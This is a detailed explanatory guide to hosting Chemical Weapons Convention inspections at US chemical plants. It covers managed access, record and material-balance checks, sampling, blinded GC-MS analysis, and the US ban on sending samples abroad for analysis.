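Under the Convention's procedure, the host takes the photographs that inspectors request, so it can choose an angle that leaves out an unrelated machine. If that angle also leaves out the valve the inspectors asked about, they can require a new picture. BIS rules state that the inspection team "may take photographs", which could lead an American company to expect inspectors to use their own cameras.

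Paragraph 48 also requires the host to have the means to take "instant development photographic prints". Unlike ordinary film, which had to be developed later, an instant print let the inspectors check the picture on the spot and let the host see what would leave the site.

The paragraph has no separate rule for digital cameras. A digital camera with a printer serves the same purposes, because both sides can check the image on a screen and print two copies in minutes. Inspectors in the UK bring laptops and printers. But a strict reader could say that a digital print is not an instant development print, so the escort should confirm at the start that the inspectors accept digital prints.

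A digital file is also riskier than a single print because someone can enlarge it to read a label in the background, copy it any number of times, or find the time and location stored in it. The host should use its own camera, with a blank memory card and the wireless functions off, and examine each picture at full magnification before handing it over. Providing only a printed copy reduces these risks, if that is enough for the inspectors. A host that wants to crop a picture should show the inspectors the result and let them decide whether it still shows what they need.

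### Information under US export control

US companies may hold information that neither they nor the escort can disclose on their own authority. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control the export of military goods and technology, including technical data on Schedule 1 chemicals and some Schedule 2 chemicals. Under Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, nobody may disclose ITAR-controlled technology to the inspectors without US government authorization, even if the company has consented to the inspection.

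The company has to tell the host team which of its technology falls under these controls, if it knows. It should do so when it receives notice of the inspection, so that the host team can seek authorization or prepare another answer before an inspector reaches for a folder of controlled data. For example, an inspector who wants to know whether a laboratory is making a nerve agent doesn't need the instructions for making it, and might be satisfied with a look at the equipment and a list of the chemicals in stock.

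Inspectors may sometimes need export-controlled data to settle a question. Part II of the Verification Annex obliges the state to provide the information that inspectors need, and makes no exception for national export controls. When no other evidence will do, the US government has to authorize disclosure or accept that the inspectors will report the question as unresolved.

### When a doubt remains

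Under paragraph 51 of Part II, inspectors must promptly raise any unexplained finding, which the Convention calls an ambiguity, through the state's representative. The representative must provide enough clarification during the inspection to resolve it. If a question about an object or building remains open, the inspectors can ask for a photograph of it. If they still can't resolve the ambiguity before the inspection ends, they notify the Secretariat immediately and include the question, the explanations and any photographs in their report.

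The escort should ask the inspector exactly what is in doubt. The company can answer "We want to see the workshop" only by opening the door, but "We want to know why the workshop has a gas scrubber" may need only an explanation, a maintenance record and a look at the pipe that leads into the scrubber. If the inspector prefers not to explain, the escort can point out that access to other parts of the site depends on there being an ambiguity.

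The two sides can agree to extend the inspection if a clarification takes longer than expected. A company may not want inspectors to stay longer, but a short extension is usually better than an unresolved question in the report.

### A secret process in an undeclared building

In the example of the two briefings, the dye company's manager offered a limited view of the building with the confidential pigment process. On the second morning, an inspector notices a large air filter on that building's roof. He asks to go inside with two colleagues, look at the control screens and photograph the vessels.

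The mandate covers a visit to the pigment building, because unusual air filtration can be a sign of Schedule 1 production. The building is part of the plant site, since the same managers run it and the Schedule 2 plant. The site has no facility agreement, so the state has to grant access under the managed access rules. The inspector wants to know what the filter is for, and that reason for access does not extend to the temperatures on the control screens.

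| Response | What the inspectors can establish | Risk to the company | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | What the equipment is and how the company uses it | Three people see the layout, recipe and control settings | They resolve the question quickly |
| Managed access | What the vessels, pipes and filter are for | One person sees the layout | They resolve it, perhaps after asking for more access |
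| Refusal | Only what they can see from outside | The secret stays safe for now | They report an unresolved question, and possibly an uncertainty |

The escort proposes managed access and asks for 30 minutes to prepare. Staff log off the screens, cover the labels on six drums of additives and take the recipe off the wall. One inspector, a production engineer, enters with the plant manager and the technical adviser, while a colleague waits at the door. The inspector follows the duct from the roof filter, which catches pigment dust, down to a dryer. He then picks one of the six drums, and the manager uncovers its hazard symbols but not the product name. A staff member photographs the dryer and the duct from an angle that leaves out the reactors.

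If the inspector still has doubts and asks why one vessel has a corrosion-resistant lining, the manager can name the acid the process uses without disclosing the amount or the temperature. The escort can widen access further, for example by letting the second inspector in. Starting with limited access and adding to it makes sense, because nobody can take back what an inspector has already seen. But if the first offer is only a glance through the doorway, the inspectors may conclude that the company is hiding something.

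Managed access can't prove that the other five drums are harmless. A violator could offer the same tour and hope the inspector picks a harmless drum. The tour is convincing because the inspector traced the duct and chose the drum himself, and both the duct and the drum fit the manager's explanation.

Full access would be reasonable if the secret were only in the recipe, since inspectors learn little about a recipe by looking at closed vessels. If the secret were the design of a new reactor, covering the labels would protect very little, and the company would need to shroud the reactor while leaving its pipes visible. Refusing access is the worst option here, because it would breach the state's duty to clarify and the inspectors could still ask for a photograph of the building.

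At an OCPF, the state would have more room to bargain, because the inspectors and escorts would have to agree on how much of the building to open. Both sides would also have less time. Six hours of arguing over the pigment building would use up a quarter of the inspection, and the inspectors might have to leave before they had seen enough of the declared plant.

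## Records review and the material balance

Inspectors can see what is in a plant on the day they visit, but they need the company's records to find out how much of a chemical the plant handled last year. They compare these records with the declaration. At Schedule 2 sites, they also use the records to check that nobody has diverted any of the chemical.

### From the annual total to a single batch

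The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advises Schedule 2 companies to start by explaining their record-keeping system: what operators write down, how the figures reach the database, and how staff used them to prepare the declaration. The inspectors then trace the declared annual figure to summary sheets, and then to records of individual batches, deliveries and transfers.

Suppose a company declared that it consumed 37.5 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year, in 75 batches of half a tonne. The inspectors might add up the monthly summaries and then ask for ten of the original batch sheets. Even if they choose the sheets themselves, at random, they can miss false entries. If five of the 75 sheets are false, the inspectors have about a 52 percent chance of picking at least one.

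The OPCW's guidelines for briefings at Schedule 2 sites list the records inspectors generally request and the purpose of each.

| Record | What inspectors use it for |
|---|---|
| Annual and monthly summaries | Checking the declared amounts and looking for diversion |
| Batch sheets, daily stock figures and on-screen data | Testing whether the summaries are reliable |
| Certificates of analysis | Finding the purity of the Schedule 2 chemical |
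| Waste and emission analyses | Looking for diversion and for scheduled chemicals |
| List of all chemicals on site | Checking for Schedule 1 and undeclared scheduled chemicals |
| Business registration and certificates | Confirming the site's name, owner and address |

In the UK, inspectors also look at invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. These are useful because other people produced them, often at another company. If the inspected company can't provide enough records for a material balance, the inspectors may record an uncertainty.

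### How far back the records go

At Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, inspectors check records from the three previous calendar years and the current year up to the day of the visit. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, they check records from only the previous year and the current one. For an inspection on 15 June 2026, a Schedule 2 site would need records from 1 January 2023, and an OCPF from 1 January 2025. The UK government says inspectors at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites can go back further by agreement.

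Companies can easily misjudge how many years of records they need at hand. The records section of BIS's *Part 716* specifically mentions activities since the start of the previous calendar year, but BIS tells Schedule 2 companies elsewhere that inspectors will ask for a three-year balance. The British checklist for Schedule 2 sites lists three years of production, import and export records but only one year of purchase and dispatch records. A three-year balance requires all of these for the full period, so companies should also have the older purchase and dispatch records ready.

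### The balance for one year

For one chemical over one year, the two sides of the material balance should be equal:

**opening stock + received + produced = consumed + shipped + losses + closing stock**

Every figure has to refer to the pure chemical. Ten tonnes of a 95 percent solution count as 9.5 tonnes.

In this invented example, a Schedule 2 company buys thiodiglycol, uses most of it to make an ink ingredient and sells the rest.

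| Available during the year | Tonnes | Accounted for | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 12.0 | Consumed | 37.5 |
| Received | 40.0 | Shipped | 8.0 |
| Produced | 0.0 | Waste | 0.3 |
| | | Closing stock | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **52.0** | **Total** | **51.8** |

The company cannot account for 0.2 tonnes, or about 0.4 percent of what it had available.

The OPCW's *Schedule 2B Mass Balance for Non-Diversion*, a guide to calculating balances for chemicals such as thiodiglycol, arranges the figures differently. Inspectors leave losses and stock adjustments out of the sum, calculate what the closing stock should be, and compare the result with a physical count. In this example, they would expect 6.5 tonnes and find 6.0. The waste records explain 0.3 tonnes of the difference, which leaves the same 0.2 tonnes unexplained. This method is stricter because the company has to support its losses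 with evidence. Otherwise, it could make any balance come out right by entering a loss.

In the guide's worked examples, each year's calculated closing stock becomes the next year's opening stock. Inspectors compare the calculated stock with a physical count only once, on the day of the inspection, so a gap could date from any of the years under review. A company that counts its stock every 31 December can show in which year the gap appeared.

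Diluted chemicals also complicate the balance. Inspectors subtract thiodiglycol from the balance when a company dilutes it to 30 percent or less, but a stronger blend stays in the account until the company uses or ships it. If a company dilutes five tonnes to 40 percent, leaves the blend in its warehouse and subtracts it anyway, the physical count will be five tonnes higher than the calculation, although nothing improper has happened.

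States also disagree about how to count some mixtures. When a product contains two chemicals from the same family of phosphorus compounds on Schedule 2, some states count both if their combined concentration exceeds 30 percent. Others count only a chemical that exceeds 30 percent on its own. Ten tonnes of a product with 40 percent of one and 20 percent of the other would count as six tonnes in some countries and four in others. The OPCW recommends following each state's approach, and advises its trainers not to raise the matter because it might confuse trainees. Escorts should learn their own state's approach before an inspector asks.

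Companies should avoid the consumption equation that BIS publishes. It puts the amount consumed on both sides, so the two amounts cancel out and leave opening stock equal to closing stock. The company in the example would fail that test only because it ended the year with six tonnes less than it started with.

### Explaining the missing 0.2 tonnes

According to BIS, gaps can result from waste, reblended batches, calculations, and material left in drums or tank wagons. The OPCW's briefing guidelines also list calibration problems and destruction of the chemical. Several of these could explain the gap in the example.

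| Possible cause | Records to check | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical was less pure than the company assumed | Certificates of analysis for each delivery | At 99.5 percent purity, 40.0 tonnes contain 39.8 tonnes of thiodiglycol |
| Residue stayed in the drums | Drum counts, and weights of some empty drums | Half a kilogram in each of 200 drums is 0.1 tonnes |
| The scale read too high at delivery | Calibration certificates and the supplier's own weights | An error of 0.5 percent on 40.0 tonnes is 0.2 tonnes |
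| Staff washed some of it out of the equipment | Cleaning logs and waste water analyses | Twenty tonnes of water containing 1 percent is 0.2 tonnes |

Because so many explanations are plausible, the company needs a record that supports the one it gives, and it has to apply any correction consistently. For example, if it ignored purity in every figure, correcting them all would reduce both totals by 0.5 percent, and almost the whole gap would remain. Correcting for purity closes the gap only if the company overlooked it for deliveries and allowed for it everywhere else.

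The direction of the gap also helps rule out causes. Here some of the chemical is missing. Staff entering a reblended batch twice as consumption cannot be the cause, because that would make the outputs too high. A surplus might come from an unrecorded delivery or undeclared production.

The OPCW recommends that companies calculate the balance before the inspection and prepare explanations for any gaps. This also gives them time to correct the declaration if they find an error.

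### Checking consumption against the product

A material balance can add up even if the consumption figure is false. A company that diverted 2.5 tonnes could add that amount to its recorded consumption, and the totals would still match. Inspectors can test for this by comparing recorded consumption with the amount of product the plant made.

Suppose each tonne of thiodiglycol normally yields 1.6 tonnes of the ink ingredient, so consuming 37.5 tonnes should produce 60 tonnes of product. If sales and stock records account for only 56 tonnes, the plant probably consumed about 35 tonnes, and the inspectors have to ask what happened to the other 2.5. The check is fairly independent because the product has its own stock counts, invoices and customers. US rules support the check by requiring companies to provide records of the movement of declared chemicals, their raw materials and the products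 made from them.

A yield check can reveal a large false entry, but yield varies too much for the check to show whether a few hundred kilograms disappeared. If yield varies by 2 percent, the estimate of consumption could be wrong by 0.75 tonnes, nearly four times the 0.2 tonnes missing in the example.

Yield is also often a trade secret. The company could let inspectors calculate it on site for batches they choose, and ask them to report only whether it is consistent with the declaration. The company should not give inspectors an invented yield, because a chemist can estimate the theoretical maximum from the reaction.

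For plants that produce a Schedule 2 chemical, inspectors also check the declared production capacity and how the company calculated it. If a plant could make 500 tonnes a year but reports making only 50, maintenance and downtime records should help explain why.

### How large a gap matters

Published guidance gives escorts little help in deciding which gaps are serious. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) provide a standard sentence for Schedule 1 inspections that found no "significant discrepancies", but don't define "significant". The British guide treats "considerably inaccurate" amounts as an issue requiring further attention, but gives no figure. Two of the OPCW's worked examples show a physical count 5 percent higher than the calculated stock, without comment. BIS expects companies to explain deviations and doesn't exempt small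 ones.

A percentage alone would be a poor test. In the example, 0.4 percent is 200 kilograms, a fifth of the amount at which a plant has to declare thiodiglycol. At a plant handling 5,000 tonnes, the same percentage would be 20 tonnes, twice the inspection threshold. For BZ, the incapacitating agent, 200 kilograms would be 20 times the inspection threshold. Inspectors need even greater precision at Schedule 1 facilities, where they weigh individual containers, subtract the weight of the packaging and compare the result with the records. The OPCW's form allows quantities in milligrams.

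Escorts should look at how much is missing, how dangerous the chemical is and whether the shortfall recurs. Random errors tend to cancel out over several years, so a shortfall of 0.2 tonnes every year is more worrying than a single shortfall followed by a similar surplus the next year. But a badly calibrated scale can also produce the same error every year, so the company should check its scales before anyone draws a conclusion.

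### Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs

BIS tells companies that inspectors at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs don't need a material balance. Spot checks of production logs, maintenance records and utility reports should be enough to show that production was within the declared range. Under British guidance, however, Schedule 3 companies should expect a material balance. ISP, Sweden's export control authority, gives Schedule 3 companies a list of records similar to the British one, including batch figures, raw material purchases and waste.

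The American approach fits the purpose of these inspections better, since they don't include a specific check for diversion. But inspectors can also use a balance to check a production figure, so they may have a legitimate reason to ask for one. A Schedule 3 company should prepare a balance for its own use. Before the company hands over the balance, the escort can ask which declared figure the inspectors want to check.

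At OCPFs, inspectors check the total amount of declared chemicals produced in the previous year. Because companies declare this as a range, small errors rarely matter. For plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, one range runs from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A plant that made 4,000 tonnes could miscount by hundreds of tonnes without changing its declaration, but one that made 1,010 tonnes needs more careful records.

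### Protecting prices, customers and recipes

The documents that prove a quantity often contain secrets as well. An invoice shows a price, and a batch sheet may show the whole recipe. The company can usually give inspectors an edited copy that leaves the relevant figures visible:

- **Prices.** Staff can cover prices, discounts and payment terms on invoices, leaving the chemical, quantity, date and buyer.
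- **Customers.** The buyers of a declared Schedule 2 chemical have to stay visible, but the company can cover the names of customers who bought only unrelated products.
- **Recipes.** On a batch sheet, inspectors need the batch number, the date, the amount of scheduled chemical added and the amount of product made. Staff can usually cover temperatures, catalysts and other ingredients.

A company could redact so much that a document no longer proves anything, so the technical adviser should check a sample of each type of redacted document before the inspectors arrive. The company should never redact a quantity that the material balance depends on. If the inspectors doubt a redacted copy, a staff member can show them the original with a card over the secret part.

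NACWC, the Indian authority, tells companies that the balance covers only the products under inspection, so staff can filter database records by product. They should run the search while the inspectors watch, because a printout prepared beforehand could leave out deliveries or batches. A staff member should operate the computer so that nobody opens an unrelated file by mistake.

According to BIS, inspectors must keep all information they review on site and return it at the end of the visit, unless the company agrees otherwise. The records officer should number each document, note when the inspectors receive it, and check it off when they return it. The OPCW's report templates help because they include lists of the records reviewed and of any items taken off site. Staff can shred spare copies before the inspectors leave.

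Inspectors still leave with information after returning the papers. The OPCW's report form for Schedule 2 sites includes a table of annual stocks, purchases, consumption and shipments, so these figures leave the site even if every invoice stays behind. The limits on inspectors don't apply to BIS and other US agencies with jurisdiction, which can ask to copy the same records under the US rules.

### What a balance cannot reveal

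A balance covers only the material in the company's records. Suppose the company in the example secretly buys another 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol, processes it at night and keeps separate accounts. If none of it is in stock when the inspectors arrive, the official balance still shows a gap of only 0.2 tonnes. The inspectors would have to find signs of the second operation elsewhere, such as unusually high electricity use, extra waste or a reactor running during recorded downtime. If the chemical came from abroad, the exporting state's declaration might also reveal the purchase.

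Inspectors can't easily detect small thefts either, because an employee who takes 200 kilograms a year may leave a gap no larger than ordinary measurement error. Counting the drums also doesn't confirm that their labels are correct, so inspectors may need to test the contents.

The balance also doesn't cover the chemical after it leaves the factory. Inspectors can match the 8.0 tonnes shipped with invoices and delivery notes, and ask what products the buyer makes from the chemical, but these records don't prove what the buyer did with it. A buyer that uses only those 8.0 tonnes a year stays below the inspection threshold, so routine inspectors may never visit.

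## Taking and analyzing samples without exposing trade secrets

A company's records can balance even if a drum contains something other than the chemical on its label. A chemical test can show what is in the drum. But a few milliliters from a reactor also contain traces of catalysts, additives and by-products, and a competitor's chemist could work out much of the process from them. The host therefore has to manage who takes the sample, who keeps each part of it, what the instrument displays and whether any of the sample leaves the country.

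### How often inspectors take samples

*Chemical Analysis in Verification* (Forman and Gregg, 2014) explains that the Convention's sampling rules depend on the type of site. At Schedule 2 sites, sampling "shall be undertaken to check for the absence of undeclared scheduled chemicals". At Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), it "may be" undertaken. The rules for Schedule 1 facilities neither require sampling nor rule it out.

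In the Convention's first nine years, inspectors sampled at Schedule 2 sites only a few times, at the state's request, and never at Schedule 3 sites or OCPFs, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention: Sampling and Analysis* (2006). The OPCW began an 18-month trial of sampling during Schedule 2 inspections on 1 July 2006 and kept sampling after the trial ended. Forman and Gregg counted 68 Schedule 2 sampling missions by July 2014, or eight to nine a year since the trial began. *Sampling and Analysis Relevant to the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (about 2014), by Emily Dearing Crampton Flood of the OPCW laboratory, gives a similar figure of eight to ten a year.

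The OPCW table of inspections for 2024 lists 42 at Schedule 2 sites but doesn't show how many included sampling. If the rate has stayed the same, inspectors sample at about one in four or five. This is well below what "shall" requires, but sampling takes a bulky instrument that is slow to set up, and the OPCW usually sends two more inspectors to do it. A Schedule 2 company should prepare for sampling at every inspection, although most inspections probably won't include it.

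### The request and the sampling point

When inspectors at a US plant ask for a sample, the host team informs the company and checks the request against State Department rules. The sample must serve the inspection's aims and comply with the Convention's confidentiality annex. The host team's leader also asks the company whether taking the sample would be unsafe or would needlessly delay production. The company can raise concerns, but under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the head of the US national authority can require it to provide the sample.

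Before a sampling request is granted, the host team and the inspectors negotiate the method of analysis and which scheduled chemicals to look for. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that the host team will suggest alternatives to sampling that would satisfy the inspectors when it can. A purchase record or a look inside a vessel may answer some questions, but an alternative is harder to justify at a Schedule 2 site, where the Convention calls for sampling.

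Inspectors would be unwise to accept a short list of target chemicals, because a violator would leave off the one it was hiding. Searching for every scheduled chemical in the OPCW's database does an honest company little harm beyond slightly raising the chance of a false match.

Samples come from the points named in the facility agreement. If there is no agreement, the host team considers the sampling points the plant already uses. Using these is quick and safe, but the company chose them long ago, and that choice determined which parts of its process are easy to sample. Inspectors can ask for raw materials, intermediates, final products, waste, or wipes from reactors and pipes.

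Competitors can often buy the final product, so a sample of it reveals little. A sample of an intermediate is more sensitive because it shows how the company makes the product. Waste and wipe samples are often the most useful to inspectors, since they may contain residues of whatever the plant made the week before. An escort who wants to protect an intermediate could offer waste from the same line and a wipe sample from the empty vessel, and ask for an analysis that does not reveal the by-products.

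### Taking and splitting the sample

Representatives of the state or the plant take the sample while the inspectors watch, under paragraph 52 of Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex. The inspectors may take it themselves only if the state or the plant agreed in advance. US law lets the plant's owner or operator decide who takes the sample. The Bureau of Industry and Security prefers that plant staff do it, and would limit inspectors and escorts to samples, such as soil, water and wipes, that they can take without operating equipment.

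It is safer for plant staff to draw the sample, because they know which valves are under pressure. But this also gives the inspected party brief control of the sample, and an operator could draw it from a line that colleagues had just flushed with clean solvent. Inspectors can reduce this risk by choosing when the sample is taken, supplying the bottle and keeping it in sight until it reaches the laboratory bench. Escorts should want the same precautions, because an honest company can't easily challenge a bad result if nobody knows where the bottle was for ten minutes.

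According to Crampton Flood's OPCW paper, inspectors need only small samples, usually 250 milliliters of a water-based liquid, 5 milliliters of an ordinary organic liquid, 10 grams of a solid chemical or 250 grams of soil. They divide each sample into eight portions, though the American bulletin and the OPCW laboratory's paper give different counts of these portions.

| Purpose of the portion | American count | OPCW laboratory's count |
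|---|---|---|
| Kept by the inspected state | 1 | 1 |
| Analysis on site | 2 | 2 |
| Joint custody of inspectors and hosts | 1 | Not listed |
| Possible analysis off site | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

The two counts differ by one portion, most likely because the OPCW laboratory includes the jointly held portion among those set aside for outside laboratories. With two laboratories, four portions would give each of them two, and the fifth would stay sealed as a reserve in case their results disagreed. But neither document explains the other's count, and practice may have changed between 2006 and 2014. The escorts should agree with the inspectors on what each portion is for before anyone opens the sample.

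Five milliliters of liquid make eight portions of about 0.6 milliliters. The instrument uses about a thousandth of a milliliter for each run, so one portion could supply many repeat tests, or many tests unrelated to chemical weapons. The escort team's technical adviser should therefore number each portion and record its seal, its holder and what eventually happens to it.

US companies can ask for unused samples back, but under the Convention, outside laboratories must return leftover material to the Secretariat. A company that wants that material back, or wants proof that it was destroyed, should say so before the samples leave the site.

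### How the instrument identifies a chemical

Inspectors mainly use a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer (GC-MS). The chromatograph separates the chemicals in a mixture, and the spectrometer identifies them.

An analyst prepares the sample, often by drawing the chemicals of interest into a solvent. An automatic syringe injects a tiny amount into the chromatograph, where heat turns it into vapor. A gas such as helium carries the vapor through a long, thin tube coated on the inside. Some chemicals cling to the coating more than others, so the chemicals reach the end at different times.

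As each chemical comes out of the tube, the mass spectrometer breaks its molecules into electrically charged fragments and measures their masses. The pattern of masses, called a mass spectrum, helps identify the chemical. Forman and Gregg show the spectra of two nerve agents from the same family as VX. Their largest fragments are identical, but smaller details of the spectra differ, and one agent leaves the tube about 40 seconds before the other. A chemical's spectrum and the time it takes to leave the tube are together much stronger evidence of its identity than either alone.

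Before testing the plant's sample, the inspectors calibrate the instrument and run a mixture of known chemicals. They also run blanks, which should contain none of the target chemicals. If a target appears in a blank, the contamination came from the solvent or the instrument, not the plant. At the end of the day, they run the known mixture again to check that the instrument still works.

The inspectors' instrument can detect scheduled chemicals at concentrations as low as 1 to 10 parts per million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Inspectors could therefore detect 200 grams of a scheduled chemical left from past production in a waste tank holding 20 tonnes, a concentration of 10 parts per million, provided the chemical had not broken down and nobody had emptied the tank.

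The test shows whether a chemical is present, but not how much. Inspectors can't use it to fill a gap in the material balance or to tell whether a mixture contains 20 or 40 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical. A trace impurity and a deliberate product both appear as a match, so inspectors need other evidence to tell them apart.

GC-MS also can't detect every scheduled chemical. The Schedule 1 toxins ricin and saxitoxin need separate test kits, which work much like a home pregnancy test and take about 20 minutes.

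### Whose instrument to use

Inspectors have a right to bring and use approved equipment. In the United States, they can also agree to use the company's instrument or, in special cases, a mobile laboratory run by the US Army. The mobile laboratory is useful if the inspectors' instrument fails and the plant has none, but waiting for it may prolong the inspection.

Companies may prefer to use their own instruments because the raw data then stay on a computer they control. But the inspectors may need to change the instrument's settings, and they have more reason to doubt the result because the company's staff maintain the instrument. Running the known mixture and the blanks in front of the inspectors would ease some of these doubts.

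The Bureau of Industry and Security proposes, as a general rule, that the company also test a sample from the same point as soon as possible, with the host team present. This gives an honest company time to explain an impurity and provides a second result to compare with the inspectors'. A violator could use that time to prepare a false explanation, but it couldn't change the portions the inspectors already hold.

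Escorts should pay particular attention to the OPCW inspectors' hand-held infrared and Raman devices, which identify a chemical from the way it absorbs or scatters light. One of them can analyze a sample through glass, quickly and without preparation. According to Forman and Gregg, these devices had no restricted mode to hide unrelated results in 2014. If a company agrees to a blinded test in the laboratory and then lets an inspector point a Raman device at a confidential additive, it has lost much of the protection it negotiated.

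### What blinded analysis hides

An ordinary GC-MS run shows every chemical the instrument can detect. Blinded analysis reveals only the answer to the question the two sides have agreed on, so it could also be a model for testing AI systems without revealing their contents.

The inspectors' computer runs AMDIS, a program developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. AMDIS separates the spectra of chemicals that leave the tube at nearly the same time, then compares each spectrum with the OPCW Central Analytical Database and scores the match. It treats a chemical as identified if the score is above 80 out of 100. The two nerve agents in Forman and Gregg's example each scored 97. The score measures how similar two spectra are, so a score of 85 does not mean an 85 percent chance that the chemical is present. The final result shows only the target chemicals, not the rest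 of the mixture.

Blinding limits what appears on the screen, but the raw data file still contains measurements of the whole mixture. Anyone with a copy of the file and ordinary software could examine the company's additives later. The escorts therefore need to know where the computer stores the file and to settle, before the inspectors leave, what happens to it. A company that uses its own instrument can install the same blinding program and keep the file.

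In 2014, the database held about 5,200 mass spectra and smaller collections of other measurements (Blum and Mamidanna, *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2014). The OPCW laboratory and its partner laboratories supply new data, outside experts check them, and the Executive Council approves additions. The group that checks new entries held its 62nd meeting on 2 and 3 September 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* catalogue.

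### What blinding costs the inspectors

No database can contain every scheduled chemical. Blum and Mamidanna point out that a single entry on Schedule 2 covers an unlimited number of phosphorus compounds. If a violator made one that was missing from the database, or a new poison outside the schedules, the program would show nothing. An unrestricted analysis would at least show the inspectors an unknown compound, which they could compare with large commercial libraries.

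A clean blinded result therefore means that the program found none of the listed chemicals above the detection limit. This is useful evidence at a plant where inspectors worry about a known nerve agent. It is much weaker evidence against a skilled chemist who knows what the database contains, and the OPCW makes the database available to all member states.

False positives, in which the program reports a scheduled chemical that is not there, are also harder to resolve. Crampton Flood's OPCW paper calls them, together with impurities from the production process, the biggest challenge in sampling. It adds that restricted analysis may stop chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. A company whose trade secrets are protected this way can therefore remain under suspicion because of a false positive.

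Suppose inspectors test waste from the dye plant described earlier. The program reports a phosphorus compound on Schedule 2 with a score of 83, and the manager says the plant has never used it. Deliberate production is possible, but contamination, an impurity or a wrong match is probably more likely. The escorts could suggest the following steps, starting with those that reveal least:

1. Run the blank again, then test the second on-site portion.
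2. Compare the time the chemical took to leave the tube with the time in the database.
3. Test a sample from the same point on the plant's own instrument.
4. Let the plant's chemist open the raw data and show the inspectors the full spectrum of that one compound.
5. Send sealed portions to outside laboratories.

The fourth step would usually be worth taking. The company reveals only one component of its waste mixture. If that component turns out to be a flame retardant from a supplier's packaging, the inspectors can record the explanation and stop. If the company won't show even one spectrum, outside analysis becomes more likely, and an outside laboratory would receive the whole mixture.

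To help a company prepare, US advance teams can compare past analyses from the plant with the OPCW database to find any awkward matches before the inspection. The company can then look for the cause while its suppliers can be reached, rather than late on the last night of the inspection.

### Laboratories outside the plant

The Convention calls for on-site analysis where possible. Under paragraph 55 of Part II, inspectors may send samples to outside laboratories if they consider it necessary, and paragraph 57 requires at least two laboratories to analyze them. The team leader recommends off-site analysis to the Director-General, who chooses the laboratories from a designated list.

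To join the list, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and good results in the OPCW's proficiency tests, which require it to identify chemicals hidden in samples. Its last three results must be at least two As and a B. A laboratory earns an A by identifying every hidden chemical with no errors in its report, and fails if it reports a scheduled chemical that isn't there. This standard is stricter than a match score above 80, which gives an honest company good reason to welcome a second analysis by one of these laboratories.

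| Date | Designated laboratories | States | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 21 | 17 | 8 |
| August 2024 | 30 | 25 | 1 |
| March 2026 | 29 | 24 | 4 |

The 2015 figures come from *Verification* (2015), by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, and the 2024 figures come from the OPCW (2024). The latest figures are in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). The network of designated laboratories has grown, but suspensions change from year to year, and a suspended laboratory can't receive real samples.

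The laboratories work under confidentiality agreements, and the OPCW does not publicly disclose which ones took part in a particular case, according to its *Designated Laboratories* page. These rules lower the risk of a leak but can't remove it, because the host can no longer watch what people do with a portion of a sample once it leaves the plant.

Inspectors have rarely sent samples to outside laboratories. The Scientific Advisory Board's working group says the laboratories first handled real samples in 2013, for the United Nations investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, so they received none from industrial plants in the Convention's first 16 years. The OPCW sent the Syrian samples to the laboratories on 2 and 4 September and had preliminary results by 10 September. That was quick for such sensitive work, but a Schedule 2 inspection lasts at most four days, so inspectors would normally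 have left the plant before such results arrived.

### The American ban on analysis abroad

Section 304(f)(1) of the US Implementation Act forbids transferring a sample collected in an inspection to a laboratory outside US territory for analysis. The US Senate had made this a condition of ratifying the Convention. The ban covers the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands and its designated laboratories in other countries.

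The United States has two designated laboratories, as it did in 2006. One is an Army laboratory and the other is the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Neither failed a proficiency test between 2023 and 2025. The Director-General can therefore follow both the two-laboratory rule and the US ban on sending samples abroad, but only by choosing these two. If the OPCW wants to use a laboratory in another country, US law prevents the transfer, even though the Convention allows it.

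The main argument for the ban is that a sample contains far more information than the inspectors need. A designated laboratory has better instruments than an inspection team, and many of these laboratories belong to defense ministries. A company may reasonably worry that a foreign government would learn about a valuable catalyst. Secrecy agreements do little to reassure the company if it could never prove who broke them. The ban also does little to hinder inspectors as long as they can resolve almost every question on site.

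But outside analysis matters most when a question is serious and the two sides don't trust each other. If inspectors found signs of a nerve agent at a US plant, other states would have to accept results from the two American laboratories, both funded by the US government. The UN investigation in Syria excluded all seven laboratories from the five permanent members of the Security Council, including these two. Results from those two alone would be even harder to defend in a dispute about the United States.

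The OPCW could partly answer this objection by testing the laboratories. It could send each one the plant's sample along with controls, which would be blanks and similar mixtures spiked with known chemicals, without revealing which was which. A careless laboratory would probably make mistakes on the controls, but a dishonest one might still recognize the real sample unless the OPCW could make the controls from very similar material, which the plant would have to supply.

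The ban also leaves no spare laboratory. If one of the two American laboratories lost its good standing, the OPCW could not arrange outside analysis of an American sample without breaking US law or the two-laboratory rule. In March 2026, four of 29 laboratories were suspended. If each American laboratory faced the same odds, the chance that at least one was unavailable would be about 26 percent, or about 62 percent at the 2015 rate of suspension. The American laboratories' recent results suggest that their real risk is lower, but a third laboratory would make the arrangement much safer.

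The arrangement would work even less well if other states copied it. Only China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States have two designated laboratories each, and recent test results suggest that one of India's is among the four now suspended. None of the other 188 members of the Convention could meet the two-laboratory rule at home, so one that objected on principle to sending samples abroad would in effect be refusing outside analysis altogether. It's hard for the United States to criticize such a refusal while it keeps its own ban on exporting samples.

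If a dispute concerns one compound, the company could agree, as a compromise, to let the OPCW send the compound's spectrum to foreign experts while the liquid stays in the United States. This would need no change in the US law, because section 304(f)(1) covers samples and doesn't mention data. The experts would have to trust that the spectrum came from the right sample, so the inspectors should make the measurement themselves from a portion under joint seal. This would settle many arguments about a doubtful match, but not a suspicion that the plant had supplied the wrong liquid.

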